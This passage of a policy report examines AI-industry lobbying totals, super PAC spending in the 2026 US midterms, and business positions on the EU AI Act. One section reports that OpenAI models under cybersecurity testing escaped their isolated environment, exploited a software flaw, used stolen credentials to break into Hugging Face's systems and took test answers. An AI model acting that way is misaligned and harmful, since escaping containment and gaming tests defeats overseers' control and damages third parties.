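The other figures in the table come from Issue One, an advocacy group that wants less money in politics, and Axios. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives the 2025 totals for Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the two trade associations. The rest are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from these tallies.

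| Organisation | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $71.2 million | — | — |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $16.6 million | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | — | — | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | — | — | $60,000 |

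Legis1 put Meta's 2025 lobbying total at $30 million, and Issue One put Alphabet's for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.3 million. Small differences between such totals mean little because, according to Legis1, companies amend their reports and trackers disagree about how to count subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms.

The totals also don't show how much anyone spent on AI. A company must list the subjects it lobbied on, but not the amount it spent on each or which side it took. The Chamber reported 33 issue areas in 2025, and Legis1 notes that they include tax, trade, immigration and energy. If the Chamber had split its lobbying money equally among them, each area would have received about $2.2 million, less than OpenAI spent that year. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety and privacy as well as AI.

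The subjects of lobbying are more informative for Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little except AI. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, while OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. "These aren't two companies fighting the same fight," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. Anthropic's list is closer to its public statements than OpenAI's list is to its own, although Axios found that all the major developers were following the government's work on safety standards.

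Anthropic's lobbying spending has also grown much faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. But it had urgent business in Washington besides safety laws. It was fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took some of those models offline for weeks. A company facing those disputes would have hired lobbyists whatever its views on catastrophic risk.

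OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Federal reports leave out lawsuits, public campaigns and lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed all the frontier laws so far. In June the Chamber announced an anonymous gift of $100 million, the largest in its history, for a campaign in Congress, the states and the courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Reveals $100 Million to Boost Policy, Courts Agenda* (2026) reported that none of it would go to elections. The gift fits the Chamber's public opposition to new regulation. But outsiders can't tell whether the donor has an interest in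 AI, so the gift does not help show how much influence technology companies have over the Chamber.

### The campaign groups

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, according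 to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it, which Bloomberg Government reported under the misleading headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the money went to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the group did not use it for elections. The donation can still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for the group's other work and leaving more of its other donations for elections. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

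Anthropic also set up a conventional political committee in April, AnthroPAC, which employees fund through voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year. Meta took a more direct approach, announcing in 2025 that it would put tens of millions of dollars of company money into super PACs to support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to campaign groups before the midterms. The figure gives a fair idea of the scale, but it reveals little about what the industry as a whole wants because it combines companies with individuals, and donors who want strict rules with donors who want almost none.

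By October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. One of the donors was a researcher at OpenAI, whose president was funding the opposite side. People who want regulation often complain that they cannot match the industry's money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was no longer true by October.

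### What the campaign money achieved

The networks' largest fight was the June primary for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, a state AI law. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

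Both networks were more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

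Win rates are a poor way to judge super PACs like Leading the Future. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats would inflate Leading the Future's win rate in the same way. It may still buy goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills in 2027, which is probably its main purpose.

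Graham's defeat doesn't prove that voters punished her for taking AI money, since Democrats won almost everywhere that night. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cited a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but larger shares named other issues. The clearest verdict was on a local issue unrelated to frontier models, with voters rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

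Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of what Curi called an internal revolt at OpenAI. The gift would have been more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Private lobbying and public statements

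Some technology companies have previously asked for regulation in public while resisting it elsewhere. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules. In May 2020 the newspaper reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, was helping to set up American Edge, a group that campaigned against tighter regulation of technology companies.

In June 2023, TIME reported OpenAI's best-known case: in 2022 the company had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. A month before that report, Altman had asked US senators to license AI development. The two requests are not quite contradictory, because Altman wanted licences for models far more capable than GPT-3, but the senators heard only the stricter request.

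In July 2026 Issue One wrote that Meta had worked behind the scenes to amend the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, with a clause that would have given the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. Two months later Zuckerberg argued that AI developers need no coordinated slowdown, partly because they already face significant liability for harm. If Issue One is right, Meta was trying to reduce one kind of liability shortly before Zuckerberg used liability in general as an argument against a slowdown. However, Issue One campaigns for the bill and did not publish the clause, and Zuckerberg was talking about training AI models safely.

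A trade association can also do the lobbying that a member prefers not to do itself. *The United States*, published by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, quotes a witness to the last days of California's 2025 legislative session. She counted about a hundred people lobbying in the Capitol, half of them there to kill one bill on automated decisions. They included lobbyists for BSA and for TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Her account doesn't show what any one member wanted, but it does show that a fight over rules on AI use can attract far more lobbyists than a company's published statements on frontier safety would suggest.

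In the Senate talks of September 2026, by contrast, the private positions of OpenAI and Anthropic that leaked were close to their public ones.

### The July intrusion and the employees' letter

OpenAI's position changed most during the summer. In January it offered candidates an election-year agenda that *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) described as unusually bold. The agenda included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains and age checks for children, but Jones mentioned no binding safety rules for frontier models. By 9 September, Chris Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory rules and supporting four California bills. He attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some of the bills to a jump in model capabilities.

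In July OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face that Amodei later cited in his call for a slower pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on cybersecurity problems. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they took the test answers.

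Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. Days later, OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Outside safety experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never intended to release.

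The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared on 28 July and drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the means to slow down later if necessary.

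### Belief, reputation or business

OpenAI says it changed its mind about the danger. The intrusion makes this credible because it gave its researchers direct evidence that their test environments could fail. Lehane's proposal to require companies to promptly notify an organisation whose systems a model has entered also seems to draw on the Hugging Face incident.

But a sudden change of belief does not explain some facts well. OpenAI had already rejected "blanket safe harbors" on 2 June, weeks before it disclosed the intrusion. One of the four California bills concerned children's use of companion chatbots, and more capable models are an odd reason to support that bill. Researchers' beliefs also do not settle a company's policy. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter and its researchers could see the same progress, yet Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September.

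Concern for OpenAI's reputation explains the timing better. The same week as Lehane's announcement, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the intrusion, the Associated Press reported. The California legislature had already passed all four bills, and Governor Newsom signed two of them at about the same time, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them. Employees had shown that they would object in public.

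Yet a company that cared only about its image could have asked for something less risky. The rules OpenAI requested would require it to report future embarrassing failures. The request also put it at odds with President Trump, who on 14 September dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", only months after his administration had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Reputation explains Anthropic's position less well, because Amodei had already called for binding regulation in June, before the intrusion.

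Both companies have possible business reasons to support rules. The government had held back their models with few published rules, and a written law might be more predictable. The Next Web argued that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mostly burden smaller companies. According to Campaign Legal Center, both developers were also preparing to go public at valuations close to $1 trillion each. Investors may prefer clear rules to the risk that one company's accident leads Congress to punish the whole industry.

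The planned share sales could equally have led the companies to say less. Buyers at that price are paying for rapid growth, and a promise to slow development if it becomes unsafe makes that growth less certain. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI but paid for the campaign against state laws, so a wish to profit from OpenAI's success doesn't by itself explain support for regulation.

Pressure after the intrusion probably explains when OpenAI moved, and business interests help explain its preference for rules it can already meet. Some change of belief is still the best explanation for its willingness to accept a legal duty to report its own failures. The case for sincere belief is stronger for Anthropic. It supported SB 53 in 2025 and gave Public First $20 million five months before the intrusion. At the time of that donation, the administration opposed most new AI rules and was already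 in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The money could also help produce a Congress friendlier to Anthropic, but a company mainly seeking friends in Washington in early 2026 would have found it easier to fund the other side.

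## How business groups and developers divided in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act combines rules for AI developers with rules for the use of AI, which American legislators usually put in separate bills, so companies had to respond to both at once. Most frontier developers accepted the rules on models, while businesses that use AI concentrated on delaying the rules on uses. The main exceptions were Meta, which wanted to abolish the rules on models, and the French developer Mistral, which joined the businesses campaigning for a delay.

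### Two sets of duties

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its developer rules cover "general-purpose" models, which the Commission defines as models that took more than 10^23 FLOPs to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The compute threshold is a thousandth of California's, and the act sets no minimum revenue, so it covers many small developers. They have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

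Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOPs, the same figure that Anthropic proposed in its June 2026 framework. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of these models must reduce the danger of cyberattacks, of AI that manipulates people or escapes human control, and of harm to fundamental rights. SB 53 does not cover manipulation or fundamental rights.

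If the Denver bank opened a branch in Dublin and used its AI agent to score Irish loan applicants, the act's use rules would apply. They cover "high-risk" uses, which include credit assessment, hiring, education and law enforcement. AI systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery also count as high-risk. The scoring tool's supplier would have to manage the tool's risks, document it and assess it before selling it. The bank would have to follow the supplier's instructions and have trained people oversee the tool. Answering a question about a lost card is not high-risk, but the bank would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI.

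The penalties for developers are much larger than in California. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### Who signed the code of practice

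In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers comply with the rules on models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the act by following the code, and other developers have to prove compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

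Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

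Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement, saying the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed but worried that the act and the code might slow AI development in Europe, depart from existing copyright law and expose trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but objected to the rest of the code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. This is consistent with Musk's record in the United States, where he supported SB 1047 and his company sued over Colorado's use rule.

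Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. In October 2025 it asked the Commission to pause the whole act and remove the rules on general-purpose models (Meta, 2025). It wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead, and to rely on existing data protection, consumer and product safety law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes almost the same argument in Washington. But Meta also called the act's high-risk rules disproportionate, even though those rules regulate uses.

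Meta's technical objections vary in quality. It said that developers cannot count training computation precisely, and noted that even the EU's AI Office allows a 30 per cent margin. That imprecision matters for a model near the threshold but not for one trained with ten times the threshold amount. Meta made a better point, as the AI Alliance and CalChamber have about American bills, that a threshold can miss efficient but capable models. It also wrote that the concerns about systemic risk behind these rules had "not materialised", nine months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

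Meta's refusal to sign fits Mark Zuckerberg's later statement that each company should judge the safety of its own models. Neither the cost of compliance nor Meta's business model explains it well. Meta could afford the paperwork far more easily than Mistral, which signed. Both companies had released open-weight models, so a wish to protect open releases does not explain why they chose differently. Copyright may have mattered more to Meta, but xAI shared that concern and still signed the safety chapter.

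The signatures are weak evidence that developers support regulation. The act binds a developer whether or not it signs, so signing may be the least burdensome way to comply. OpenAI also hoped that joining a European scheme like this one would count as compliance in California.

### The campaign to stop the clock

About a week before the Commission published the code, more than 50 European business leaders asked it in an open letter to suspend the act's main duties for two years. The American investment firm General Catalyst leads the EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz, and executives from a sugar producer and a maker of board games. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the rules on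 general-purpose models.

The second request is surprising from companies that mostly buy AI. The rules on models require developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, which is close to what American banks have been asking for. A European bank or retailer therefore stood to gain from rules that its chief executive wanted to postpone. The letter did give a practical reason for delay, as the code was not yet available a month before the duties began.

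Some signatories also had reasons to care about developers' costs. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, both signed the request for a delay. General Catalyst, another signatory, had invested in Mistral, and ASML, which also signed, became Mistral's largest shareholder two months later. Mensch had already argued in 2023, while legislators were still writing the act, that it should regulate products and not the models underneath them. When the delay did not come, Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the code of practice.

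The main associations focused on the high-risk rules. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, welcomed the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone them. Its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) called overregulation "a persistent burden" and asked for a constant stream of similar measures. AFME, an association of banks, listed the delay as its first recommendation in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

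DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) made the most detailed case for a delay. The technology industry association argued that companies could not comply because technical standards and official guidance were late and several countries had not set up their regulators. It wanted legislators to pass the postponement separately so that they would have time to debate larger changes, including letting existing product safety regimes apply the AI requirements to goods such as machinery and radio equipment. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also asked for more realistic deadlines. Both associations wanted fixed dates, whereas the Commission had proposed dates that could be brought forward once standards were ready.

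Representatives of small technology firms also wanted a delay, but they criticised the large model developers. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, called the act's goals worthy of support. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025) wrote that only 15 of 45 planned standards had been published and only eight countries had clearly named their market surveillance authorities. He said large model developers could absorb the burden but small firms could not, and warned against "pressure from powerful incumbents". His organisation wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least August 2027, and until six months after the standards, guidance and test facilities were ready. In that campaign, it did not ask for a delay to the rules on models, which fall mainly on the large developers.

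SMEunited, which represents small firms and crafts businesses in general, also supported a delay until standards were ready. Niestadt (2026) reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that small firms answering the Commission's consultation had asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

The argument about missing standards was strong, but the compliance cost estimates were less reliable. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which several business organisations signed in March 2026, said that a small firm developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. It attributed the first figure to the Commission's original assessment, but Niestadt reported that the maximum cost in that assessment was €10,000. The two figures probably differ because they cover different work.

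The statement also cited a €600,000 figure from a study by the German AI Association and General Catalyst's research institute. The study's lead author, Robert Kilian, later signed the open letter that General Catalyst's initiative had organised. The study therefore came from supporters of the campaign, though that does not make it wrong.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57 in June 2026, with 174 abstentions. They took effect on 27 July. The associations got their fixed dates, but the timetable for the rules on models did not change.

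| Duties | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as loan scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards were late and national regulators were not ready. It also lets the Commission relax AI Act requirements for a product if existing safety law gives equivalent protection, which is part of what DIGITALEUROPE wanted. Companies still have to support AI literacy among their staff, but the wording is weaker than before. Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews (2025) that the original proposal was deregulation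 "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That description fits the delay itself poorly, because the delay helped thousands of ordinary adopters and their small suppliers.

The rules on models were not delayed, partly because they did not depend on the missing standards. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that the code of practice had filled the gap for developers. Politics may also have helped, since most of the companies with the heaviest duties were American and nearly all of them had already signed the code, while the high-risk rules would have reached businesses in every member state. At least one industry group wanted the omnibus to raise the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the omnibus proposal did not do so.

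Enforcement has begun with few staff. Stan (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can demand documents, access models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler described supervision before August as "very cooperative". Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

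### How far the American pattern repeats

Some American positions carried over to Europe almost unchanged. Anthropic supported transparency for developers in both places, and Meta resisted rules on models in both. Banks and other adopters worked hardest on the rules that bound them directly. The July 2025 letter united developers and adopters, as did the campaign that summer for an American moratorium on state AI laws.

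CCIA's European branch, like its American parent, was more critical than some of its members. When the code appeared, the branch said it imposed a disproportionate burden on developers. Google and Amazon, both CCIA members, signed the code within weeks.

American associations say that a single national law would solve much of their problem with differing laws. The European Union has a single law, the AI Act, but its business groups still complain that it overlaps with sector rules on products, data and cybersecurity. Meta complained that some countries had named more than ten authorities to oversee the act. Duplicate assessments are a real cost for a machinery maker. But the European campaign suggests that uniform rules would not end business opposition in the United States, because many companies also want fewer duties or more time.

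Mistral is the clearest difference from the American case. The American companies that want binding rules are among the leading developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI would exempt smaller rivals. The European act has no such exemption from its basic duties. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is a challenger that sells to European industry and has industrial companies among its shareholders. Its interests are closer to its customers' than Anthropic's are to those of most members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. An American law without a revenue threshold might push smaller American developers into a similar alliance with industry.

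The comparison is limited because most of these statements date from after the AI Act became law, when companies were arguing about dates and paperwork rather than whether to regulate. A group's request to wait for missing standards is weaker evidence of what it wants than its opposition to a new bill would be. The EU also has few frontier developers, so European politicians could regulate the most advanced models with little effect on domestic companies. The Trump administration put pressure on the EU as well, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

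Signing the code is weaker evidence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's beliefs than their lobbying in the United States. By signing, they chose how to comply with a law that already bound them, but in Washington they have asked for duties that Congress has not yet imposed.
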